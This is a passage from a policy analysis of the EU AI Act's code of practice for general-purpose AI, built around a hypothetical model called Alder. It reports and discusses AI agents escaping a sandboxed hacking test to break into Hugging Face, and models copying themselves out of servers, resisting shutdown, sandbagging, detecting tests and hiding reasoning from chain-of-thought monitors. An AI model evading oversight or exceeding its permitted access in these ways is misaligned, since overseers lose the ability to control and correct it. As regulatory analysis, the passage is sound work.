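The developer then compares the results with its tiers. It has to leave a safety margin, since the testers may not have brought out everything the model can do, and users may find ways around the safeguards. If Alder comes close to the second hacking tier in August, the developer may have to act as if Alder had reached it.

A company that signs the chapter promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risks again. The scientists wanted governments to be able to halt development, but under the chapter the developer decides whether to stop.

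The developer also chooses the safeguards. The chapter's examples include filtering the model's inputs and outputs and training it to refuse certain requests. For Alder, the developer might let only vetted security companies use the model's hacking abilities. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

The chapter sets a more definite minimum for protection against theft. The developer must plan for disloyal insiders and for outside attackers without state backing, whom the chapter describes as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also plan for any other attackers it expects, which could include states. This falls short of the security against state-level hackers that the scientists wanted for exceptionally capable systems. The chapter also lists specific measures, such as encryption and restricted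 access to data centres, but a company can use alternatives that achieve the same aim. A model less capable than one anyone can already download is exempt, because stealing it would give a criminal little advantage.

The AI Office doesn't have to rely on the company's description of its security. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that on 24 August 2026 the Office sent leading AI companies formal requests for details of their security practices.

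### The report to the AI Office

By the time Alder goes on the market, the AI Office must have the developer's model report. The report has to contain:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- the results of the risk assessment, and any available reports by outside evaluators;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- a description of how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months.

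The developer can't black out anything unless national security law requires it. Smaller companies may give less detail.

The developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith and it supplies, without delay, a shorter interim report that includes the justification. The hospital firm could therefore be using Alder for about three weeks before the AI Office sees the complete test results. Even a report submitted on time may arrive on the day of release, too late for the AI Office to study it beforehand.

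The public may see much less. AI Frontiers' article describes summaries of the framework and model report as compulsory, but a company only has to publish them as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It need not publish a model summary if the model counts as similarly safe. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised these conditions for limiting public scrutiny. They are also vague enough that a company could easily persuade itself that publication isn't necessary.

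### Who is responsible inside the company

The chapter distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing how the company manages systemic risks, managing them, monitoring that work, and checking whether it is adequate. At Alder's developer, a board committee could oversee the work and the head of research could manage the risks. A chief risk officer could monitor how the risks are managed, and an internal auditor could check whether that management is adequate.

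A company that follows this arrangement properly is presumed to meet the requirement. The executive who monitors the risks can't also run research or product development. This separation is sensible because a head of product who has promised customers an AI model by a certain date isn't the best person to judge whether to delay it. A company can choose a different arrangement, but it has to describe it in its framework and loses the presumption.

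The people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these rules and adds a checklist for dividing responsibilities, which it describes as the area most in need of clarification.

The chapter requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include staff surveys, clear messages from management, and not retaliating against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities. These examples are not separate duties, so the chapter protects whistleblowers less than it first appears to. Other EU law may still protect them.

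### Monitoring and incidents

After release, the developer has to monitor how people use Alder and what the model does, because no developer can foresee every use. If Alder's customers start connecting it to hospital networks, a scenario that looked far-fetched in August may become realistic by December. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to use information from this kind of monitoring in risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

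The developer must update its model report when the report's justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a large change in how people use the model. If the developer wants to give Alder a new tool that materially changes what the model can do, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before customers get the tool.

If Alder is among the developer's most capable models on the market, the developer must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, so the first is due by about 1 March 2028. The developer can skip this update if it will release a more capable model within a month, if Alder hasn't changed, or if Alder counts as similarly safe for every systemic risk. The AI Office must receive any updated report within five business days of its approval.

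The deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm.

| Harm in which the model was involved | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the loss of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

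The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. Suppose a patient dies after Alder makes up a dose. If the hospital discovers the cause in October and the developer hears about it on 3 November, the first report is due by 13 November. The developer must also look for incidents in sources such as press reports and research papers, and help customers report them.

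The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to deal with the related systemic risks. The developer first judges whether it has done this, but it must explain the cause to the AI Office, which can disagree. It must keep its incident records for at least five years and its technical documentation for at least ten years after release.

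The developer has to review its framework by 1 September 2028, a year after Alder's release. It must do so earlier if it has reason to think that it isn't following the framework or that the framework no longer works. The review covers any breaches and the reasons for them, and how the developer expects its models to change over the next 12 months.

### What companies' frameworks contain

Several companies had published safety policies before the code existed. In July 2025, CSET reported that almost no companies seemed to define acceptable levels of risk in their practices. It also cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

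In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, found capability thresholds in nine policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. This finding seems more favourable, but both can be right. A capability threshold sets the point at which a company needs more safeguards, but not how much danger may remain once they are in place. The chapter requires companies to set both, which would be a real change if they give more than a general assurance about the remaining danger.

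METR also wrote sample frameworks based on the code. In the August 2025 version, METR (2025) lists risks to review in wording close to the chapter's. This is reasonable for a template, but it also shows that a company could repeat much of the code without revealing anything about its own decisions. In the November version, METR (2025) takes a stricter and more useful reading of the required "high-level description", under which a company must explain how it will meet all the commitments on assessing and reducing risks.

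At the end of July 2026, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). This is the company's own account. METR's outside comparison records what the policies contain but doesn't judge whether companies follow them or meet the code. An independent assessment would have to judge both, and much of the evidence is in reports that only the AI Office receives in full.

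The best public indication of a problem with the frameworks is the taskforce's July 2026 discussion of "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover what a company may do when a competitor releases a more capable and possibly unsafe model. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* explains that a company might then consider changing its own approach to safety. The reasoning is that releasing another dangerous model adds little harm if people can already use one.

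This can be true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all, as Floridi and his co-signatories feared in 2023. The exception for similarly safe models is different because it compares a new model with one whose risks are acceptable, not with whatever a competitor has released.

The AI Office didn't rule out such clauses, but it insisted that companies use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. It also attached strict requirements for evidence and procedure in its 3 August report on the meeting, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

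### Companies that set their own limits

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions it has little power over. Companies still partly decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Their definitions are also hard to compare. Two developers could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions while each follows its own framework.

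CSET and the AI Frontiers article both reply that companies have to set their limits in advance, so they can't choose convenient ones when a release is near. This is too optimistic, because the chapter lets a company update its framework and doesn't forbid raising a limit. If Alder passes the second hacking tier in August, the developer could redefine the tier and keep its September release date. It would have to record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. Having to disclose the change should deter some companies.

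Martino Lena also argues that companies don't have to disclose these choices as decisions. This is only partly true of companies that signed the chapter, which must explain to the AI Office how they decided to go ahead, keep track of their other key decisions and be able to justify their choice of methods. The objection is stronger for the public, which may see only a summary. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing how companies make them.

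A better reply to the objection is that the AI Office can reject a company's limits. CSET wrote that signing the code gives companies a "presumption of conformity", but under the chapter's terms, following the code isn't conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. The AI Office could accept that Alder's developer had fully followed its framework and still find that the framework allowed too much risk. Under the Act, the Office can demand documents, test the model and request corrective measures.

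But the AI Office needs an argument for why a limit is too high before it can reject it. The chapter requires methods that are "appropriate" and often "state of the art", and it defines the state of the art as going beyond what companies already accept as best practice. That gives the AI Office a reasonably firm basis for criticising a poor test, but a weaker one when the test is good and the dispute is about how much danger people should tolerate. It can compare the frameworks and challenge a company whose limits are much looser than the others', but this doesn't help if all the companies are too lenient. The results may also arrive only on the day of release, or three weeks later, so hospitals could already be using Alder when the AI Office objects.

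## How the Act and the code treat loss of control

Loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory has to assess, and probably the one where the AI Office will find it hardest to judge whether a company's limits are too loose. It is also the danger that worried Bengio, Hinton and Russell most. The Act's articles on GPAI models don't mention it. A recital mentions it briefly, and the chairs of the code turned that mention into a named risk with a definition.

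### Where recital 110 got its wording

*Recital 110* explains what the legislators meant by systemic risk. It first lists major accidents, serious consequences for public health, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal or discriminatory content, all familiar subjects of EU law. Control appears in a second list, which the legislators attributed to "international approaches". They took most of it from two texts of autumn 2023: *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) and the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.

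| Phrase in recital 110 | Earlier text with the same words |
|---|---|
| "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Bletchley Declaration |
| models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | G7 code |
| "the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" | G7 code |
| an event that leads to "a chain reaction" affecting a whole city or community | G7 code |

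The idea of testing for self-replication predates both the Act and the code. The White House's July 2023 commitments for AI companies, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI*, already mention a model's capacity to copy itself. The G7 governments later added a model's capacity to train other models.

Bengio and colleagues also wanted regulators to test for self-replication, but their paper came out three months after the companies' commitments, so it can't have been the source. The source of the phrase about human intent is less clear. The Bletchley countries adopted it about a week after the paper appeared, and the scientists' warnings earlier in the year may have helped put control on the summit's agenda, though the wording alone can't show this.

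France, Germany and Italy were all at Bletchley and belong to the G7, so they had already recognised "issues of control" as a possible source of substantial risk about two weeks before they circulated their plan for self-regulation. They disagreed with the scientists about what the law should do, but a recital that repeated their own declarations required no concession from them.

The legislators also left the word "catastrophic" out of the recital. The UK government's text of the declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The recital's worst case is the chain reaction, which could affect a city, a field of activity or a community, while the scientists' worst case was human extinction. The phrase "issues of control" is also mild and could describe a chatbot ignoring an instruction.

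The Act also echoes the Bletchley declaration in its definition of high-impact capabilities. The declaration described frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the Act uses the same phrase.

Recitals impose no duties, but Samwald and colleagues cite recital 110 as grounds for their list of four risks. They also cite Article 56, which requires the code to take international approaches into account. The wording thus went from a summit declaration to the recital, and then to commitments that companies sign.

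### The definition in the code

The chairs define loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition is much clearer than the recital and close to the "corrigibility" that the Parliament wanted in Article 28b and the negotiators dropped in December 2023. The Parliament would have required developers to build models that people can correct, whereas under the code developers assess the risk that people will lose control of a model and keep that risk acceptable.

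| Named risk | What the developer has to consider | Who would intend the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Attacks or accidents that the model makes possible, for example because it helps people to design or obtain a weapon | An attacker, or nobody in the case of an accident |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Possibly nobody |
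| Cyber offence | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example because the model finds and exploits security holes automatically | An attacker |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do | Whoever wants to influence them |

The chairs describe the other three as risks from "enabling" something, usually something a malicious person wants to do. Loss of control can happen without such a person, so by including it the chairs rejected the three governments' view that the risks of AI lie in its uses.

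The definition doesn't specify how much control people have to lose, or for how long. Suppose Alder, the model from the earlier example, keeps restarting a process on its developer's computers and the engineers need an hour to stop it. They have lost control in the ordinary sense, but this is hardly a systemic risk. The chairs indicated scale for cyber offence and manipulation with words such as "large-scale" and "large populations", but they left each developer to work out when a loss of control is serious enough to count as a systemic risk rather than a malfunction.

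### Capabilities and tendencies

The chapter has a long list of features that may give rise to systemic risks. Fourteen are capabilities, or things a model can do, and ten are propensities, or things it tends to do. Those that matter most for loss of control are:

- capabilities to act autonomously, plan far ahead, evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, automate AI research, and recognise that someone is testing it;
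- propensities to depart from what people intend, resist changes to its goals, seek power, collude with other AI models, and disregard the law.

The developer must also consider the model's circumstances, including its access to tools and computing power, how closely people supervise it, and how easily someone could steal it. The list is not exhaustive, and a feature on it is only a possible source of risk. For example, customers also want AI agents to be able to plan far ahead.

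The distinction between capabilities and propensities matters less for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal who wants malware supplies the intention, so the model only has to be able to help. People would lose control of a model that nobody is misusing only if it were able to evade their control and, in some situation, did so.

The developer must still define its risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities. This rule is cautious because if Alder can copy itself to an outside server, it reaches a tier even if it never tried to in any test. But a developer could also define the tier as "can copy itself and tends to do so", and a model that hid the tendency would then stay below it.

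### What Alder's developer has to do

Alder's developer has to set measurable tiers for loss of control. The first tier might be that Alder can complete a day's computer work without help, the second that it can copy its own parameters out of a badly protected server, and the third that it can keep running while engineers try to stop it.

It then needs scenarios. In one, Alder maintains the developer's servers. When an engineer is about to switch it off in the middle of a task, Alder copies itself to a rented computer so that it can finish. The testers build a replica of the servers, give Alder the same tools and see how far it gets. The code's requirement that testers match the skills of the people who might misuse the model is of little help here, because this scenario has no such people.

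The rules on security are more specific. The chairs count AI models among possible "insider threats", along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies. The developer has to reduce the risk of a model copying itself out of the developer's systems, for example by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to other computers. The developer also has to check training data for tampering, because a model that helps to train its successor could sabotage the work. The chapter's other examples of safeguards include removing training data that might teach a model to misrepresent its own reasoning, and defending against a model that can disable its other safeguards.

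If Alder copies its parameters to an outside computer, the developer has to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. If the sandbox stops the copying at the last moment, the event is a near miss, and the developer doesn't have to report it as a serious incident. The AI Office could still learn of a near miss after release, because the developer may have to update its model report, but before release there may be no report to update.

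In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities, and OpenAI informed the AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns against taking this as proof that the rules work well. It argues that the reporting duty has important gaps, and that regulators should interpret it according to its purpose so that similar incidents don't go unreported.

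The code's security duties end when a developer publishes a model's parameters. There is then nothing left to steal, but this is an odd place to stop for loss of control, because once thousands of people have copies of Alder, the developer can't modify or shut down any of them. The chairs included the way a company releases its model among the sources of risk. A developer can choose to withhold the parameters at first, but the chairs did not require this.

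### Why loss of control is harder to measure than misuse

Testers can measure the risk of misuse with what the code calls "human uplift studies". For example, they can ask one group of novices to plan a cyberattack with the model's help and another group to plan one without it. If the first group does much better, the model is dangerous in novices' hands. There is no similar comparison for a model that acts against people's wishes, and no history of accidents from which to estimate how likely that is.

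Tests can miss rare behaviour even if the model isn't concealing anything. Suppose testers give Alder 1,000 tasks in which it could copy itself, and it never tries to. If the probability of an attempt is p per task and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no attempts is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that Alder tries to copy itself in fewer than about 3 tasks in 1,000. If customers give Alder a million similar tasks, the test result is compatible with almost 3,000 attempts.

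This calculation also assumes that Alder behaves the same way in tests and at work. If it can detect a test, 1,000 good results show only how it behaves when it detects one. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which is called sandbagging. This would make tests for misuse unreliable too, but it matters more for loss of control because deceiving the people in charge is part of that danger.

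In October 2023, the scientists listed models pretending to obey as a failure known only from theory. By July 2025, the chairs treated it as something testers had to plan for. They defined "deception" to include a model that detects an evaluation and then underperforms.

More recent evidence supports this caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chairs, describes models as increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident and concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to hide what they could do. Even so, a test that relies on agents not noticing it is poorly suited to agents that study how people score them.

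As remedies, the chairs suggest that testers train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, examine its internal calculations, or read its "chain of thought", the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem. All of these help, but a chain of thought doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. If a developer penalises Alder whenever it writes about avoiding oversight, Alder may stop writing about it without changing what it does. The chairs also mention that training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to spot. They require developers to describe such limitations to the AI Office, and to tell it if a model's reasoning becomes harder for people to read.

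### Models that stay inside the company

Some of these dangers could arise before a model is released. A developer may use an unfinished model to write code, run experiments or train its successor, and may give it wide access to the company's computers with fewer safeguards than the released version would have.

The code covers this period only lightly. Suppose that in June, three months before Alder's release, researchers start using an early version to design the next model. The developer must already keep its promises to stop if the risks are unacceptable, protect the parameters and report serious incidents. It must also run tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

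But the tests in June can be simpler, automated ones. They don't have to follow the rules for full evaluations, which include outside evaluators and precautions against sandbagging. The developer doesn't have to complete the full assessment until it is about to put Alder on the market. Its report must then describe how it has used Alder to develop, oversee or test other models. The AI Office may therefore not learn until 1 September what the researchers were doing in June.

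If the company never releases the model, it may never have to file that report, because the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market. The chairs widened the code as far as they reasonably could, to cover development and the company's own use, but a code can't extend the Act. This gap is serious if the world's most capable model at a given time is one its developer hasn't released.

### The demands of October 2023 and the result

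The table compares the scientists' main demands with the Act and the code together. The code's provisions apply only to companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter.

| Demand in October 2023 | Result | What the Act and the code contain |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of frontier models | Met | Providers notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that they will |
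| Incident reporting | Met | Providers report serious incidents, though not near misses |
| "If-then" commitments by companies | Met | Signatories link risk tiers to the safeguards they would need |
| Outside audits of companies' commitments | Partly met | Signatories need independent evaluators before release, with two exceptions, but nobody outside has to audit the framework |
| Access for regulators before deployment | Partly met | The AI Office can test models, but a company can release one without waiting for it |
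| Monitoring of development and supercomputer use | Partly met | Developers estimate and track their own training compute. There is no general monitoring of supercomputers |
| Safety standards that depend on capabilities | Partly met | Each company sets its own tiers |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Partly met | The code gives non-retaliation as an example of a healthy risk culture |
| Security against state-level hackers | Partly met | Only if the company expects such attackers |
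| Liability for foreseeable and preventable harm | Absent | The Commission can fine providers, but victims have to rely on other laws |
| Licences for exceptionally capable systems | Absent | No one needs permission to train or release a model |
| Power for governments to pause development | Absent | The company decides whether to stop |
| A third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | Absent | Signatories must give the people who manage risks appropriate resources |

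The Act and the code give regulators most of the information the scientists wanted them to have, but don't let a government stop a company from training a dangerous model. The scientists had wanted such powers for systems that could escape human control, so the rules fall furthest short of what they wanted on the danger they considered worst.

Bengio and colleagues wanted companies to make "if-then" commitments promptly, "to bridge the time until regulations are in place". In the EU, this stopgap became the core of the regulation. That makes sense, because a legislature that can't say which abilities are dangerous can at least make companies decide in advance what they would do about them. But the scientists had wanted the commitments in addition to licences and government powers to intervene.

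The code also partly meets a demand in the revised version of the paper that companies be required to show that their plans keep risks acceptable. Signatories have to justify in detail why a model's risks are acceptable, but they don't have to convince anyone before releasing it.

Liability was meant to give companies a reason to be careful even where regulators see nothing wrong. Fines under the Act can't fully replace liability, because they punish breaches of duty and don't compensate anyone. A developer that follows every rule and still loses control of its model owes nothing under the Act, whatever damage the model does.

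### Is the risk too speculative?

Some critics think that loss of control doesn't belong in the law. LeCun disagreed with Bengio and Hinton at the time of their October paper, arguing that the current risks of AI did not need such urgent measures, according to VentureBeat's *AI godfathers Bengio and Hinton*. His argument was reasonable for the systems of 2023, which the scientists admitted had little autonomy. But the code applies to much more capable systems, and agents have already broken into Hugging Face. People stopped them, so the incident shows that agents can act far outside their instructions, but not that anyone has irreversibly lost control of one.

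A second version of the criticism concerns how much attention loss of control gets compared with present harms. *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that problems such as bias and breaches of privacy affect a huge range of AI systems in use today, many of which affect vulnerable people. CSER studies extreme dangers and has no motive to play them down. The comment also says that safety guarantees are exceptionally hard to establish for AI systems that can act freely in open-ended environments.

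The code's critics can also cite recital 110, which lists harmful bias and discrimination alongside control and self-replication. They might reasonably ask why the chairs ranked a harm that researchers can already demonstrate below one that hasn't happened.

Samwald and colleagues base part of their answer on the precautionary principle, which they consider particularly important where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. The principle is a good reason to include loss of control, because that harm would be irreversible and waiting for the first clear case would be a poor approach. But it does not justify leaving out discrimination, which the chairs could have kept as a fifth risk without dropping any of the other four.

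The scientists had written that dealing with present harms or future ones was "not a question of either/or". That is true of a law as a whole, but less true of a company's testing team, which has limited staff and time. The critics would have a stronger case if they could show that companies had cut their work on discrimination to pay for tests of self-replication. Without such evidence, they are right about the code's order of priorities but can't say how much harm that order has done.

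### Are the provisions too weak?

People who take loss of control seriously have the opposite complaint. If Bengio and his co-authors were right that nobody knew how to make an advanced autonomous system safe or test whether it was, requiring state-of-the-art tests achieves little, because the best existing test may still be bad.

The decisive case is one where a developer can't tell whether its model is controllable. Suppose Alder passes every test, but its reasoning shows it recognised half of them as tests. The code requires a safety margin but doesn't make clear that a risk nobody can measure is unacceptable. A cautious company would hold Alder back, but a less cautious one could widen its margin a little, describe the problem in its report and release the model on time.

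The AI Office could insist on the stricter reading, and the code's precautionary principle would support it. But the company would have run all the tests it promised, and it could point to competitors that had released similar models. The licensing power the scientists wanted would have put the regulator in a much better position, since a company without a licence has to wait while the two sides argue.

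A 2024 survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, offers some support for the measures that the chairs did choose. Experts judged 27 ways of reducing systemic risks, and three stood out: reporting incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60 per cent of the experts agreed on these in all four areas of risk surveyed, and more than 40 per cent included them in their preferred combinations. The code has a version of each. However, these are expert opinions, and nobody had yet observed how well the measures worked. Audits can also find only what the auditors know how to test for.

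### What Bengio said about the chapter

Bengio and the other chairs and vice-chairs commented on the result in July 2025, in a statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the chapter. They praised the result as the best framework of its kind and hoped it could become a starting point for global standards, but also wrote that "some legal gaps remain". They were not the most impartial judges of a text they had written themselves, and a joint statement by nine people doesn't show what Bengio would have said alone.

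The statement doesn't mention loss of control, licences or a power to halt development. But the chairs asked the Commission to declare that the stricter duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities. That would help keep loss of control in the law and make it harder to bring discrimination back onto the main list. Their request for a larger AI Office is also relevant to loss of control, because challenging a developer's claim that its model is under control requires technical experts.

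## Enforcement, and the scientists' appeals to the Commission

The AI Office could enforce the rules for foundation models only from 2 August 2026, and a larger staff would be of little use without that power. The duties for new models had already applied for a year by then, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. In the last weeks before that date, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Bengio and Russell urged the Commission to use its new powers early.

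### Who signed the code

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed the code. Meta did not sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

xAI can use the chapter as evidence that it meets its duties on systemic risk, but needs another way to show that it meets the documentation and copyright duties in Article 53. Meta needs another way for everything. If it releases a model in the stricter tier, it has the same legal duties as everyone else, but it hasn't promised to set risk tiers for loss of control or to hire outside evaluators. Signing may also help a company that gets into trouble, because Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine.

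### What the Commission can do

Only the Commission can enforce the rules for GPAI models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). The AI Office handles the Commission's enforcement. It prefers to start with informal talks about compliance and uses its formal powers if these talks are not enough (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*).

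Suppose that in October 2027 the AI Office doubts the test results for Alder, and the developer's explanations don't satisfy it. The Office can send a formal request for information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). If the answers are insufficient, the Office can test Alder under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give access to whoever runs the tests. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

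If the tests show that Alder can break into hospital networks, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, for example by limiting who may use the model for hacking. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. These powers are the closest the Act comes to the power to halt deployment that Bengio and his co-authors wanted. But the Commission would normally use them after release. They would not stop the developer from training the next model, and they would achieve little if the developer had published Alder's parameters.

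A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. If Alder's developer had a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. The maximum of 7 per cent or €35 million given in some news reports applies to prohibited practices, such as those covered by the ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

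The right to demand access to a model matters because the Commission had previously depended on companies' goodwill. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By late July, Anthropic had let the EU's cybersecurity agency examine Mythos, while the Commission was still negotiating how to test the model without endangering essential infrastructure or revealing sensitive information to the company.

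Even with the legal right in place, the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models in September, according to etailment's *KI-Anbieter erhalten erste AI-Act-Anfragen* (2026).

### The scientific panel and the AI Office's staff

The Commission appointed the 60 members of the scientific panel on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Each member acts in a personal capacity. Most work at universities, and the others come from public bodies, independent research organisations and civil society, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

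Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the stricter tier. The alert has to describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. After informing the member states' representatives on the AI Board, the Commission can use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to follow the panel's view. Unlike an open letter, an alert gives independent scientists a formal way to prompt an investigation.

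The Commission had planned to rely on these alerts during the year before it could enforce the rules, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. But it did not appoint the panel until ten months into that year, so nobody could raise an alert for most of that period.

The AI Office had 145 staff in late July, 38 of them in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Soares. If the chairs of the code were right that about 5 to 15 companies belong in the stricter tier, the safety team has between two and eight people for each. That may be enough to read a company's reports, but it is not many for testing its models too. The chairs had wanted a safety unit of 100. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising GPAI models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How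 Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Five members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, had warned the Commission in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. The Commission proposed 38 more posts. McNeil says the EU is already adding them as a new team, but Soares reports that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

The Office did get some of the other things the chairs had asked for. It opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for downstream companies to report the providers whose models they use, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The firm with the discharge letters could use the second channel if its supplier refused to tell it about the model's limitations. The Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford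 computer scientist who works on the safety and control of AI systems.

### The letter of July 2026

In July, researchers and civil society groups wrote to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risks, was one of the organisations behind the letter. Bengio, Russell and several members of the European Parliament signed it, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia whose director also signed.

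They mainly asked the Commission to make full use of its powers over GPAI models with systemic risk. They wanted it to act "with confidence and resolve" as soon as concerns arose, and to impose penalties "in appropriate circumstances", because the credibility of the rules depended on penalties. One of them, Bengio, had asked for binding rules in 2023.

Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares she thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years, so she wanted the request on record before the Commission's first decisions. She advised the AI Office to concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. She said it could begin with cyber risks but should not neglect biological risks or loss of control just because nothing had visibly gone wrong there.

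The signatories had reason to worry that the Commission might hesitate. When it fined Google €890 million under another digital law that month, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Most companies in the stricter tier are American, so a large fine under the AI Act could cause a similar dispute.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI was evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. It had removed the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing dangerous tasks, to find out the most they could do. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging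 Face's systems. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

These cases raise the question of whether the Act applies to a model that a company is still testing. Sol was OpenAI's flagship and presumably already on the EU market, so all the duties in Article 55 applied to it. It is less clear whether they applied to the unreleased model, because the Act exempts research and development before release. Lawyers argue that, because of this exemption, the Act does not cover testing, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On that reading, a developer would not violate the AI Act even if its unreleased model broke into other companies' systems, though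 other laws would still apply.

There are good arguments against that reading. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the duty to notify the Commission before a large model is finished would be odd if the Act did not apply to unreleased models. The Act also requires companies to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, so the legislators can hardly have wanted to ignore what happens during the tests.

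But the lawyers' argument is strong for a model that a company never intends to sell, because the wording of the exemption is clear enough there, and OpenAI's signature on the code doesn't change it. The Commission would have a much better case against a company that was testing a model shortly before releasing it in Europe. It would still have to explain how it could act on a break-in that happened before its enforcement powers began.

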